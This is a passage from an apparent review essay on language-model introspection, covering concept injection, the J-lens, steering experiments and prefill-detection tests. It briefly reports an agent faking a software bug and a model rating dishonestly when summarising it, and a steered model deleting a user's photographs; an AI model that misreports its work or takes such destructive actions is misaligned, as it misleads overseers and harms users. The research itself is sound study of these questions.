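The result can still be a very strange state. In another test, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced *Spanish* with *French* in its activations while it processed the question. The model then reported that the passage was in French, and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The model had French in the part of its activations that it reports from and Spanish in much of the rest, a mixture it is very unlikely to have reached on its own.

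### Which part of a concept vector does the work?

Gurnee and colleagues then applied the J-lens to concept vectors made with essentially Lindsey's method. They split each vector into a J-space part, which approximates the vector using 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance.

To see which part matters for reports, they asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of something in a category, such as sports, and then name it. They replaced the item the model would have chosen with another, such as soccer with rugby, and counted a success if the new item became one of the model's five most likely answers. They rescaled all the changes to the same size so that neither part had an advantage.

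| What the researchers exchanged | Successful trials |
|---|---|
| Pure J-lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vectors | 5% |

The injection test gave a similar result. Injecting the J-space part led the model to name the concept nearly as often as injecting pure J-lens vectors did, while injecting the remainder rarely did, even at several times the strength.

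The remainder's small effect could have been direct, or later layers could have recovered the concept and written it into the J-space. To find out, the researchers clamped the relevant J-space values at every layer and position to their values in a run without interference. The remainder's effect then fell to zero in the exchange test and nearly to zero in the injection test, so it had evidently been working through the J-space.

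Part of this result follows from the definition of the J-lens, which identifies directions that make words more likely. The clamping result does not follow from that definition, because the remainder holds about 93% of the variance and could easily have influenced the answer independently.

The split also suggests that much of what ordinary concept injection adds isn't needed to name the concept. If the J-space part has 6–7% of the variance, it is about a quarter as long as the whole vector. Doubling the injection strength doubles this useful part along with everything else in the vector. Some of what makes a strong injection abnormal may therefore contribute almost nothing to naming the concept.

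The remainder could still contribute to detection, which this version of the injection test didn't measure. It may well matter more when the model has to produce the "yes" itself.

### An injected state that goes unreported

Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, found that an injected state changed what models did but rarely appeared in their reports, which is roughly the opposite of Lindsey's result. Earlier researchers had identified a "pain direction" in open models that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of sadness, fear and non-painful sensations. Ferrara added this direction to two Qwen models and a Llama model while they did neutral tasks, then asked them whether anything had changed and, if so, what. The added vectors were 0.3 to 1.5 times the usual length of an activation.

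A steered model also writes differently, so it might work out its state from its own words. Ferrara therefore compared each report with one that the same model gave after reading the same altered answer with no vector present. For the two smaller models, the study covered 108 combinations of model, emotion, wording and strength, including runs with an adapter that removes the trained habit of denying feelings. In 106 of these, no trial had the model naming the right emotion with the vector present but failing to name it from the text alone. The larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, named the injected pain in none of 2,880 trials. Keeping the vector active during the question and answer hardly helped, with the models naming pain in at most 1.9% of trials at about the strength used in the earlier research.

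A simple classifier could still tell pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy from the activations just before the report, and with training the smaller models learned to report the state perfectly. Which vector was injected also affected decisions. When Qwen2.5-32B could either delete a user's photographs or turn on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80–83% of trials with the pain vector and 16–29% with the sadness vector.

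"Pain" may be the wrong name for this state. When the steered models completed the phrase "I feel:", the pain vector led them to write words such as "guilty", "ashamed" and "worthless". None of the 160 completions with various vectors contained a word for physical pain. A model that doesn't call this state pain may therefore be right. But that doesn't explain why Qwen2.5-32B, without an adapter, answered that nothing had changed in all 17,640 of its reports. The models were also much smaller than Opus 4.1. In addition, *Detecting the Disturbance* found that Llama 3.1 8B is sensitive to injections only in its first few layers, whereas Ferrara's main tests injected at layer 16.

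Even so, the study shows that an injected state can have some of the normal effects of a mental state, including a specific influence on choices, without affecting reports in the way introspection would require. Most of the pain direction may lie outside the J-space, which one could check by splitting it as Gurnee and colleagues split concept vectors. An unusual activation can also go undetected. The models almost never detected a vector one and a half times as long as the activation Ferrara added it to, so a model's "no" is poor evidence that its state was normal.

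### Does an outside cause matter?

A surgeon can make an awake patient see a flash of light by stimulating their visual cortex. There is no flash in the room, but the patient does have a visual sensation, and "I see a flash" correctly describes it. If the outside cause doesn't make the sensation less real, it is hard to see why it should make an injected thought of bread less real.

An electrode, though, sets off activity in the patient's own visual system, which then produces the sensation, while concept injection writes a finished pattern directly into one layer. Still, researchers recorded that pattern from the same model, and the later layers respond to it with their own weights. On the view that an occurrent state must be a disposition showing itself, the pattern at the injected layer may not qualify, but the later layers' responses could.

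We can learn about ordinary vision from an evoked flash only because the flash involves many of the same mechanisms. Likewise, we can learn about a model's ordinary states from an injected pattern only if the model processes it in much the same way, so we still need evidence about how later layers use it. The comparison with vision shows only that an outside cause doesn't by itself rule out the pattern as a state the model could have been in on its own.

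Stimulation can also make a patient's hand move, and here the cause matters more, because the hand moves without the patient moving it. Mishra and colleagues similarly liken steering to a brain-computer interface that moves muscles by external stimulation instead of natural motor control. Some mental states seem more like deliberate movements than like flashes of light. Concluding that the answer is bread requires reaching that conclusion from something else, and intending to say "bread" arguably requires having settled on saying it. An injected pattern has no such history, which seems harmless if the pattern amounts only to having bread in mind, but is a problem for any experiment that treats an injection as giving the model an intention.

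### Does successful detection show that the state was abnormal?

One could argue that concept injection undermines itself as a way to study ordinary thoughts. If models detect injections by noticing that something is abnormal, then every success is evidence that the injected state was unlike their ordinary states, and the test would be least informative about ordinary thoughts in the cases where it works best.

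Lindsey's experiments with other kinds of vector give this argument some support. Opus 4.1 noticed random vectors only once they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and then in 9 of 100 trials. Negated concept vectors, which point in the opposite direction from "bread" or "dust", worked about as well as ordinary ones at strength 4. It isn't clear what the opposite of dust would mean to a model, if anything. In both cases, the words the model claimed to notice, such as "mirror", "Pennsylvania" and "awareness", showed no discernible pattern. So a model can detect an injected vector that probably isn't a thought it could have had on its own.

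But random vectors had to be about four times as long as the concept vectors in Lindsey's main results, and even then they were less effective. The mechanism is evidently more sensitive to some abnormalities than to others, and Lindsey suggests it may respond only along certain directions. Those may include the directions the model uses for its own concepts.

"Abnormal" is also ambiguous, since an activation may lie outside the range the model ever produces or be an ordinary pattern in the wrong place. Someone who starts thinking about bread during an algebra exam may notice the thought because it doesn't belong there, but it is still an ordinary thought of bread. Lindsey describes detection in roughly this way, as a check on whether a representation fits the rest of the context. If so, a successful detection shows only that the representation was out of place.

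Some of Gemma's failures fit this description. It never detected "irony", although in one reply it denied having an injected thought and then said it felt like a character in a philosophical joke. The injection apparently influenced the reply, but a conversation in which a model examines its own mind may already be ironic enough for the concept to fit. By contrast, Gemma detected "garlic" in every trial. Measurements by Macar and colleagues are consistent with this pattern. Along the direction that separates well-detected from poorly detected concepts, questions about a language model's identity averaged −2,477 and abstract concepts −2,777, far from the 2,661 for concrete objects. However, fit with the context can't fully explain the results, because Gemma also never detected "silk" or "pillows", and Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns.

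In the gaslight trials by Singh and colleagues, models sometimes reported injected thoughts when nothing had been injected, so a model can answer "yes" without an activation outside the natural range.

A separate reply to the argument is that models can name the injected concept, which a mechanism that responds only to abnormality couldn't do. When an injection makes a model name bread, some part of the pattern must still function as a representation of bread in the later layers, and to that extent it resembles a natural bread pattern. By contrast, Opus 4.1 could detect the random and negated vectors, but the names it gave seemed arbitrary. The J-space results strengthen this reply, because the part of a concept vector that supports naming has the same format as the representation of *spider* that the model uses to count legs.

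This is a good reply for naming. But detection and naming can rely on different pathways, so a single injection could produce both a fairly ordinary thought of bread and a large disturbance, and the model could answer "yes" because of the disturbance alone.

However, injected concepts that are easier to detect don't seem harder to name. When Gemma detected a concept it usually missed, it named the concept correctly 47% of the time, compared with 66% for concepts it detected in at least 90% of trials. If Gemma detected injections only when they were too strange to mean anything, we would expect it to name the easily detected concepts less accurately.

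## Can models report momentary states that no one injected?

If models can report their ordinary momentary states, concept injection is a convenient way to study that ability. If they can't, an injection may create both the state a model reports and the only conditions under which it reports such a state.

Reports of states that no one injected are harder to test. An experimenter who adds a bread vector knows what changed and knows that the text gives no sign of it. Without the injection, the experimenter needs another way to find out what state the model is in. That state has usually come from the text, so the model could report it just by rereading the text.

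Singh and colleagues re-examined two experiments with this problem. In one, Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups according to Llama 3.1 8B's activations, gave the model labelled examples and asked it to label new sentences. It did much better than chance, but so did a simple classifier given only the vectors for the words, before any layer had processed them. In the other, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had models predict how far a remembered fact dominated a false claim in the text. Llama 3 70B was right 46% and 54% of the time on two versions of a three-way task. Classifiers given only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 50% and 55%.

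Singh and colleagues also made the groups arbitrary, so that they no longer matched the sentences' meanings, and the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common group. This counts only slightly against the model, since people can't report the combined activity of an arbitrary set of neurons either. But it means a convincing test needs a state that can't be inferred from the text.

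### Naming a sport

A model that has to choose something for itself is in a momentary state that no one injected. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it in one word. They applied the J-lens at the colon just before the answer. "Soccer" appeared strongly in a late layer, and the model answered "Soccer". Across 14 categories, the lens usually ranked ten candidate answers in much the same order as the model's next-word scores did.

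The match is weak evidence by itself, even though nobody had injected soccer, because a method for finding words that a model is disposed to say should find the word it is about to say. The agreement also grew in later layers, as the model got closer to producing its answer.

Replacing the soccer pattern with an equally large rugby pattern gives better evidence, because the model then answered "Rugby". In the wider test, the researchers chose replacements from outside the model's ten most likely answers, so the swap had to do more than decide between answers that were already almost equally likely.

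The swap is itself an intervention, so the rugby that the model reports is no more natural than an injected thought. We can still draw an inference about the natural case. If changing the soccer pattern changes the answer, that pattern probably produced the original answer. This inference is good because the soccer pattern was already there and the swap left the rest of the activation unchanged.

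However, the experiment doesn't show that the model thought of soccer before reporting it. A model that selected a sport only at the colon would give the same results. The pattern could also produce the word directly, as in Lindsey's "love" example.

### An elephant nobody injected

A chance observation comes closer to showing a model reporting something already going on. Sonnet 4.5, given a prewritten claim of detection, named an "elephant" that nobody had injected. Gurnee and colleagues noticed that "elephant" was already among the top J-lens words at a comma in the user's message, just after "If so". They suspected that the model was attending back to the message and naming a concept active there.

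If they are right, the model correctly identified the thought but was wrong about where it came from. Some of the false alarms in Lindsey's experiments might then be partly accurate too. It would be worth checking whether the concepts of apples and elephants were active when one variant of Opus 4 claimed to detect them.

The researchers' injections into the user's message show that the model can pick up a concept from there, but not that it picked up the elephant from there. A question about hidden thoughts may make elephants likely to come up anyway, perhaps because people often tell each other not to think of one. The question could have had this effect separately at the comma and at the answer. Removing the elephant pattern from the user's message without replacing it would help decide between these explanations.

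### Thinking about something on request

Researchers can also get a concept into a model's activations by asking the model to think about it. Lindsey told Claude models to write out a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". He measured how closely the activations at each token of the sentence aligned with that word's vector.

In Opus 4.1, the aquariums pattern was strong on some tokens and weak on others, for no obvious reason. It was weaker when the instruction was *not* to think about aquariums, though still slightly above the level for unrelated words. On average, every model showed this difference. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked about as well as a direct instruction. Whether a prompt remarked "I often think about aquariums" or "I don't often think about aquariums" made little or no difference, so the models were responding to more than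 a positive or negative mention.

In the Claude 3 models, the aquarium pattern was still present in the last layer, where it could affect the next word. In Opus 4.1 it had faded by that layer, so the model represented aquariums without this making it more likely to write about them.

Gurnee and colleagues ran a similar test with the J-lens. They told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the top word in several layers was "orange", and "lemon" sometimes appeared too. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 instead, the readings went from "arithmetic" in earlier layers to "nine" and then "seven". In the last few layers, the readings switched to the rest of "crookedly".

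This is a very clear example of an uninjected occurrent state. The model works out seven during the copying, at a token where the text has nothing to do with numbers, and doesn't write it down. The citrus result is less clear, because mentioning a concept could activate it almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it. An instruction to ignore a concept also made it more active than no instruction did, much as people told not to think of a white bear tend to think of one.

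#### Does the model notice when it fails?

The readings sometimes included words for the mental activity itself, such as "thinking" and "imagine". When Gurnee and colleagues told the model not to think about a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, "damn" appeared in the readings along with the bridge. Across 40 concepts, "damn" appeared in 82% of trials and words beginning with "fail" in 93%, compared with 30% and 17% for the base model. Neither kind of word ever appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept.

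Gurnee and colleagues tentatively suggest that the model notices its failure, which would be the kind of representation of its own state that Lindsey's fourth criterion requires. They are tentative because the instruction alone might produce these words. The forbidden concept appeared in nearly every trial, so there were hardly any successful attempts to compare with the failures.

These experiments all show models controlling a state, not reporting it. The researchers found the representations of aquariums and oranges by inspecting activations. Asking the model would have proved little, since the prompt had just named the topic. Lindsey suggests that this control may use the same mechanisms as talking about a topic on request. To test control and report together, one could have a model silently choose an animal, track the choice with the lens while the model copies a sentence, and then ask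 which animal it chose.

### When asking changes the state

Even in a good test, asking about a state may change it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the same passage after one of two questions. When the model was asked what the next word would be, it predicted an adjective, but "adjective" never appeared in the J-lens readings. "Adjective" did appear, while the model was still reading the passage, when it was asked what part of speech would come next.

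The same was true of line lengths. The model can track how many characters are in a line so that it breaks the next one at the right place. No numbers appeared in the readings during this task. When the model was asked for the count, numbers appeared and it answered "46". Swapping the numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the answer to "65" but didn't affect where the model broke lines.

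So a question can bring information into the part of the activations that the model reports from. This is harmless when the question is about the length of a line of text, which is the same whether or not anyone asks. It matters more when the question is about the model's own condition, which asking may change.

In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) studied questions of that kind in eight Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user. After every turn, they asked the model in a separate copy of the conversation to rate from 0 to 9 how happy it was "right now", and also how interested, focused and impulsive it was.

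They compared the ratings with probes, directions in activation space that separate, say, happy responses from sad ones. Steering a model along a probe changed how its replies sounded to an independent judge. It also moved the rating in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. On that evidence alone, the ratings would look like rough reports of internal states.

Without steering, though, the ratings were only weakly related to the probe's reading of the model's previous reply. In the 13 combinations with a significant positive relationship, the probe explained an average of 2% of the variation in ratings. Over a conversation, the average ratings for happiness, interest and focus went up while the probe readings went down.

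The ratings were more closely related to the probe's reading *after* the question, just before the model answered, when the probe explained an average of 13.6% of the variation across 19 combinations. But the question had shifted that reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the same point after an ordinary user message. A question about the length of the previous reply shifted it just as far, so the shift may come more from a sudden request for a number than from being asked about feelings.

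Asking the question does not change the activations at earlier positions. The model could in principle use them to produce its rating, but Martorell and Bianchi found no strong evidence that it does.

The ratings also weren't very specific. The rating was more closely related to its own probe than to each of the other three in only 9 of the 32 combinations. A model's rating of itself also rose and fell with its rating of the *user*, nearly as much as with its rating of "the assistant". Larger models distinguished themselves from the user somewhat better, but their ratings didn't follow the state before the question any more closely.

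This is limited evidence of introspection because the probes may measure the tone of a reply rather than an underlying state. A probe applied just before the answer may also partly pick up the number the model is about to give. All the models were fairly small, and the researchers ran them at reduced numerical precision.

Still, this is the most direct evidence so far that injection could mislead us about ordinary reports. The same ratings responded to an artificial change but hardly followed the natural ones. Steering may be a larger change than any that happens in a conversation, and so reveal a connection too weak to see in normal use. If detection of injected concepts works like this, it could be real and still tell us almost nothing about what models can report without an injection.

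Steering doesn't guarantee a report either. When Ferrara injected a "pain" state, models hardly ever named it, doing so at most 2.2 percentage points more often than under matched controls. This result may differ from the ratings partly because Martorell and Bianchi averaged over the probabilities of all ten digits, which can reveal a shift too small to change what a model writes.

### Do emotion representations last?

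Being happy "right now" could mean having a momentary reaction or a mood that lasts through a conversation. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) found that the emotion in a user's message remains detectable in a model's activations for hundreds of tokens of its reply. Something also carried over between turns in *Don't Ask*, where probe readings at the start of consecutive replies had a median correlation of 0.50. The correlation fell to 0.12 when a rating question replaced the user's next message.

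This could happen without any one state persisting. The user's message stays in the context, and the model can attend to it again at every token, so a sad message might produce a new representation of sadness each time. The sharp fall after a single question fits this explanation better than it fits a settled mood.

It is also unclear whose emotion a pattern represents. According to Gurnee and colleagues, Sofroniew and colleagues found that the same directions represent an emotion whether it belongs to the user, a fictional character or the assistant. A sadness pattern that lasts for hundreds of tokens might therefore represent the user's sadness. This could also help explain why the models in *Don't Ask* rated themselves and the user so similarly.

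Gurnee and colleagues found something similar when they asked Claude models to describe their stream of consciousness. Removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token, across a band of layers, made the descriptions much more detached and mechanical, while other changes of the same size had little effect. So these descriptions depend on what is in the J-space. But the same thing happened when the models described a person opening a letter from someone they hadn't heard from in years. The J-space seems to supply material for describing experience in general, so these results aren't evidence that the models were describing their own.

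### What outside researchers concluded

Anthropic invited three commentaries on the workspace paper and published them together as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The workspace paper takes its name from global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once.

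The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, call the paper a landmark. They distinguish the global availability of information from self-monitoring, in which a system gathers information about itself. They think Claude clearly shows global availability but see only preliminary signs of self-monitoring, which introspection requires. They suggest testing whether the J-space represents the model's confidence and its errors.

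Dehaene and Naccache also mention an ordinary case in which self-report fails. In earlier work from the same group at Anthropic, a model's account of how it had added two numbers had little to do with how it actually added them. They compare this to people, who often invent explanations for their own behaviour and can introspect mainly on slow, step-by-step thinking. If the comparison holds, a model might be able to report the "nine" it reaches on the way to "seven" but not how it got there.

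Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, separate three claims of increasing strength:

- *Privileged set.* Some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning.
- *Privileged stream.* These representations form a unified whole, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects.
- *Global workspace.* The stream also connects specialised modules in the way the theory describes.

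Butlin and colleagues find strong evidence for a privileged set but aren't convinced that there is a unified stream. For example, some attention heads are especially good at copying J-space content to other positions. The whole J-space might share this mechanism, but the published scores are averages, so each head might copy only fragments of the J-space content.

A model could report a momentary state even if it had only a privileged set and no unified stream. But there might then be no single answer to what it is thinking about. "Orange" and "crookedly" would both be active, for different purposes, and which one the model names might depend on how the question is worded.

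Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the internal workings of language models, tried to replicate the findings on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. He is persuaded that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results and says he reproduced the core claims, though his results varied considerably between experiments. Swapping the item in tests like "think of a sport" had a weak positive effect, and the instructed-thinking test was moderately successful. The experiments on planning rhymes and on arithmetic failed, perhaps because Qwen is less capable or because of mistakes in the replication.

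Nanda also points out that the J-lens only approximates the directions a model uses. A small error matters little when researchers are reading an activation, but a swap or an injection can magnify it. This might explain some of the weak effects in Qwen. For now, the clearest evidence that a model's answer depends on a thought it generated itself comes from Claude.

### Is being ready to say something an occurrent state?

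The J-lens identifies an activation as "elephant" by what that activation would make the model output, so it seems to pick out a disposition rather than an occurrent state.

But a disposition can depend on something that is happening now. A drawn bow is ready to shoot only because its string is taut at this moment. The weights are more like an undrawn bow, which could also shoot if someone drew it. They make the model able to say "elephant" at any time, but the elephant activation is present only at certain layers and tokens. The lens uses a disposition to identify that activation, which is as momentary as any other.

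Whether it is an occurrent *thought* is less clear. On Bartlett's account, an occurrent state has to be active, and J-space content is often active before the model says it. When Sonnet 4.5 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "night", the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line. Swapping "fight" for "light" changed the end of that line from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the planned rhyme influenced the word before it.

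Training a model in what it would say if asked can also change what is active in it when nobody asks. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks and trained it to write a reflection on its principles. They then tested it without interruptions, on cases where an agent had faked a software bug and the model had to summarise the work. Its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the J-lens directions for ethical and reflective words brought the score back up to 0.22.

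Other J-space content seems to do nothing. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the readings about as often when the task was to continue the passage as when it was to name the language. But the model continued in Spanish even after the researchers swapped the "Spanish" pattern for "French". As far as they could tell, the pattern played no part in writing the continuation, though it was available if someone had asked the model to name the language.

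If occurrent states have to be active, that pattern is closer to Harry's opinion of plaid ties when he isn't thinking about them. A question about the language would put the pattern to use, perhaps for the first time. The model could then correctly answer "Spanish", and its answer could depend on a pattern that was already there, even though the model hadn't been thinking about Spanish before the question.

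## What does the prefilled-output test measure?

When a model disavows a word that someone else wrote into its output, the disavowal seems to reflect some knowledge of the model's state a moment earlier. Researchers can observe this without injecting anything, so the prefilled-output test looks more natural than asking about injected thoughts. Lindsey presents it as a case where some models introspect because doing so is useful to them. But he had to use injection again to find out what the disavowal depends on.

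### The "bread" example

The user asks the model which word it thinks about when it reads a certain line, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall" from Lindsey's set, and tells it to answer immediately. The model might normally answer "crooked", but the experimenter fills in "bread" as the assistant's whole answer. The user then asks, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Claude Opus 4.1 replies that it was an accident.

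In the second version, the conversation up to that point is word for word the same, but Lindsey adds the concept vector for bread to the activations at the tokens of the line and adds nothing at later tokens. When the user asks the same question, the model now says that it meant to say "bread".

In what Lindsey calls a retroactive injection, the model processes the line with the vector present, then reads "bread" and the question. It never processes the line without the vector in that conversation, so the injection doesn't change a plan the model had already made. The injection is retroactive only in comparison with the first version, where the model presumably had some other word in mind.

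### The controls

Lindsey repeated the test with 50 random pairs of a line and a word, using injection strengths from 1 to 16 at layers throughout the tested model. Claude Sonnet 4 read up to 20 tokens of each reply and judged whether the tested model claimed to have intended the word. The apology rate is the share of trials in which the tested model called the word accidental or unintended.

In Opus 4.1, injecting the matching concept into the line significantly lowered the apology rate, but only within a range of layers. Lindsey also injected a random other concept to check whether any injection would have the same effect. If injections simply confused the model or made it more inclined to agree, a vector for origami should make it accept "bread" about as often as a vector for bread does, but the matching concept had the larger effect.

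The timing also mattered. Lindsey found no similar effect when he injected the concept after the prefill, into the user's question about the word. So the bread pattern has to be active before the word appears, not just while the model considers whether it meant to say "bread".

The effect was strongest when the injection was slightly over halfway through the layers of Opus 4.1. Injecting two thirds of the way through, where the model was best at detecting injected thoughts, was not effective.

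Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest drops in the apology rate, and many other Claude models showed smaller ones. Some of the smaller drops may be due to chance, because Lindsey reports each model's largest drop over all layers and strengths. If a model's apology rate were 90% regardless of what he injected, then with 50 combinations of layer and strength and 50 trials for each, the largest drop would typically be roughly 10 percentage points by chance alone. Lindsey partly guards against this by measuring each drop from whichever of the two controls had the lower apology rate.

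None of these conditions includes a question about a word the model chose itself. This matters because the question suggests that something has gone wrong, so a model might apologise for its own word too. A general readiness to apologise wouldn't explain why the matching concept lowers the apology rate, but it would make the plain disavowal hard to interpret. The judge also had to answer yes or no, so even a garbled reply at a high injection strength counted as one or the other.

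### Recomputing an answer or consulting a prediction

To judge whether it intended to output "bread", the model has to estimate how likely it was to produce that word. Lindsey describes two ways it could do this. It could ignore its earlier prediction, reread the line and work out what it would have produced, or it could consult that earlier prediction, or "intention". He adds that many mechanisms in between are possible, since the model can attend to anything from the raw words to its late-layer predictions.

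Neither route lets the model detect whether the experimenter or the program chose the word. If the experimenter had prefilled "crooked", which the model would probably have said anyway, the activations would be identical to those produced if the program had picked "crooked" from the model's own scores. That choice happens after the model's computation and leaves no trace except the word. So the test measures something closer to whether the model would have said the word than whether it did.

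The first route easily explains why the model disavows the prefilled output when no concept is injected. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* notes that a model can judge that a text is misguided without introspecting, as it does when it assesses a user's sentence. Any reader can see from the text alone that "bread" is a strange response to a crooked painting.

The injection result is harder to explain this way, because the model's verdict changes even though the text is the same in both versions. Lindsey also measured how accurately the model could repeat the line under the same injections, to make sure they weren't simply overwriting what it read. The model must therefore use something besides the text.

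But that something need not be a prediction. The injection changes how the middle layers represent the line, and later tokens can attend to that altered representation. A model that recomputed the line's associations would then be more likely to arrive at "bread", without using any earlier plan. Lindsey's controls don't exclude this, because a vector for origami wouldn't make the line suggest bread, and a vector added to the question wouldn't change the line's representation at all.

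The difference between layers also counts against the idea that the model uses its finished prediction to judge a prefilled word. In the experiment on telling thoughts from text, Lindsey used the same request and injected concepts at the same tokens, but let the model write its own answer instead of prefilling one. Opus 4.1 did best when he injected two thirds of the way through the layers, so "bread" must often have been its leading prediction there. Yet at that depth, injecting the concept of bread didn't make the model accept a prefilled "bread". Apparently a model can be about to produce a word and still call it an accident when it is prefilled.

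This could happen if the part of the model that checks the word comes before the two-thirds point. An injection at that point would be too late to affect the check but early enough to affect the model's response. Lindsey concludes more generally that the model may use entirely different mechanisms to report its thoughts and to check whether they are consistent with its outputs.

### Concordance heads

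Lindsey suggests that the checking mechanism may be a concordance head, a kind of attention head that Harish Kamath and colleagues had described earlier. The head's query would represent the word the assistant produced, or appears to have produced, and its key would represent the word the assistant was going to produce. A close match would indicate to the model that the word was expected.

An injection could cause such a head to register an unexpected word as expected. In a made-up example with two-number vectors, the query for "bread" is (2, 0) and the key from the line about the painting is (0.1, 3). The head multiplies the corresponding numbers and adds the results, which gives 2 × 0.1 + 0 × 3 = 0.2, a poor match. If the injection adds (2, 0) to the key, the key becomes (2.1, 3) and the score rises to 4.2. "Bread" now looks expected, although the text is the same.

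A mechanism like this would be useful outside these experiments, because tracking whether the last few words were likely helps a model estimate how predictable the rest of the text will be. It could also help an assistant detect prefills. Lindsey proposes concordance heads as a natural candidate for this mechanism, but he didn't look for them in Claude.

Even if someone found them there, we would still need to know what the key represents. The head in the example would give the same high score whether the key meant "I am about to say bread" or "this line has something to do with bread".

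### Is it an intention?

The word "intention" suggests that the injection gave the model a plan to say "bread", which it later remembered or looked up. At least two weaker interpretations are possible. The model may have had a thought of bread while reading the line, with no plan to mention it. Or the injection may have made the word and the line seem to belong together, so that "bread" was a reasonable answer.

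Lindsey recorded the vectors when the model was about to discuss the concept, which gives some support to the idea of a plan. For this reason, he finds it especially plausible that they could convince the model it had planned the word. A comment under *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* similarly suggests that steering vectors in general could contain an intention to bring the concept up soon. For example, a model mildly steered towards "ocean" may write a sentence about walking on the beach that leads up to the word, rather than just repeating it.

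However, a request to talk about bread also makes bread the topic, so the same vector should carry a good deal of ordinary information about bread. If the experimenter prefilled "bread" after another of Lindsey's lines, "Fresh bread was baking in the oven," the model would probably say that it meant to say "bread", and we could explain that answer without supposing that it remembered a plan. Injecting the vector into the line about the painting may simply make the model treat that line a little more like the line about the oven.

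Lindsey's random pairs can't distinguish these interpretations, because the prefilled word was nearly always both something the model hadn't planned to say and a poor fit for the line. Several experiments could separate the two.

- *Prefill a fitting word that the model wouldn't choose.* "Canvas" suits the line about the painting, but the model may almost never give it as an answer. If the model claims "canvas" as readily as "crooked", it is judging fit. This test needs no injection.
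- *Inject a neighbour.* With a vector for butter in the line and "bread" as the prefilled word, a model that checks for fit should often accept "bread". A model that checks for a planned word should object that it had meant to say "butter".
- *Compare vectors with different origins.* Researchers could record one bread vector while the model reads about bread but is about to discuss something else, and another just before it says "bread". If only the second lowers the apology rate at the same length, then a readiness to speak is doing the work.

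The second experiment would be the easiest to add to Lindsey's design, since he already has vectors for many words. The third is the most direct test of whether "intention" is the right word, but a vector recorded just before the model says "bread" will always contain some of the concept of bread as well.

### A related test on Llama

No one appears to have published an attempt to repeat the bread test, with its concept vectors and prefilled words, on an open model or a newer Claude model. The replications that Singh and colleagues list tested whether models detect injected thoughts. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports a failed attempt that also covered only detection.

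In the closest experiment, from *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) told Llama-3.1-70B to answer a question and then report whether someone had prefilled the beginning of its answer. The questions came in pairs, one that left the topic open, such as "Think of a food", and one that fixed it, such as "Describe haggis". They overwrote the keys and values stored for one question with those computed from its partner, instead of adding a concept vector.

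They did this in both directions. In the first, Llama answered the open question freely and correctly reported no prefill. When they swapped in the cache from "Describe haggis", Llama reported that its own answer was a prefill. They produced this error in all eight subjects they tried, though in some only when they made the swap at certain points.

In the second direction, when the start of an answer about haggis was prefilled after the open question, Llama reported the prefill. Swapping in the cache from "Describe haggis" made it stop. For the five subjects where Llama reliably detected short prefills, the probability of the verdict "prefilled" was between 0.56 and 0.99 before the swap. The swap lowered it to 0.16 for chemical elements and to below 0.01 for the other four.

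The swap worked even when it was made after Llama had finished its answer. It left the answer and the activations at the answer's tokens unchanged, so the verdict must depend on comparing the answer with something stored at the user's question. This result makes it more credible that a similar comparison happens in Claude, and the swap doesn't involve adding an artificial vector.

Llama represents how surprising each word is when it arrives, but its later verdict doesn't seem to be a report of that surprise. When G. and Lindsey limited the effect of the swap to the directions that represent surprise and uncertainty, the verdict didn't change. Limiting it to the remaining directions reproduced the whole effect.

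G. and Lindsey describe the stored material as the model's intent. But the difficulty with "intention" also applies here, because the cache for "Describe haggis" contains the request too. Haggis is a good answer to that request and pizza is a bad one, whatever the model had planned to say. A check of whether the answer fits the request would explain the results in both directions.

In 50 attempts at each open question, Llama's choice of topic was much more concentrated than its base model's, so it often has a clear favourite before it starts to answer. A better version of the experiment could look for two open questions that lead to different favourites, such as pizza and sushi, even though either food would suit either question. Swapping their caches would then change the plan while leaving the fit between question and answer roughly the same. If Llama then said it had not intended to answer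 "pizza", even though it had just chosen that answer, it would be hard to deny that its report depended on a plan.

### Style, preferences and an internal "BUT"

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested newer models without changing their activations. They used questions with two reasonable answers, such as whether the model would choose indie games or blockbusters, and kept those where the model made the same choice across seven rewordings. They then prefilled text favouring the other option. Both options fit the question, so a model that objects to the prefill can't be relying on the kind of mismatch that makes "bread" an odd response to a painting.

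Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 9–35% of these prefills when asked, depending on the text's position, and never disowned text that was its own. It often returned to its usual answer without reporting that the earlier text came from someone else. An unfamiliar style mainly affected whether the model called the text foreign, and a conflict with its preferences mainly affected whether it returned to its usual answer.

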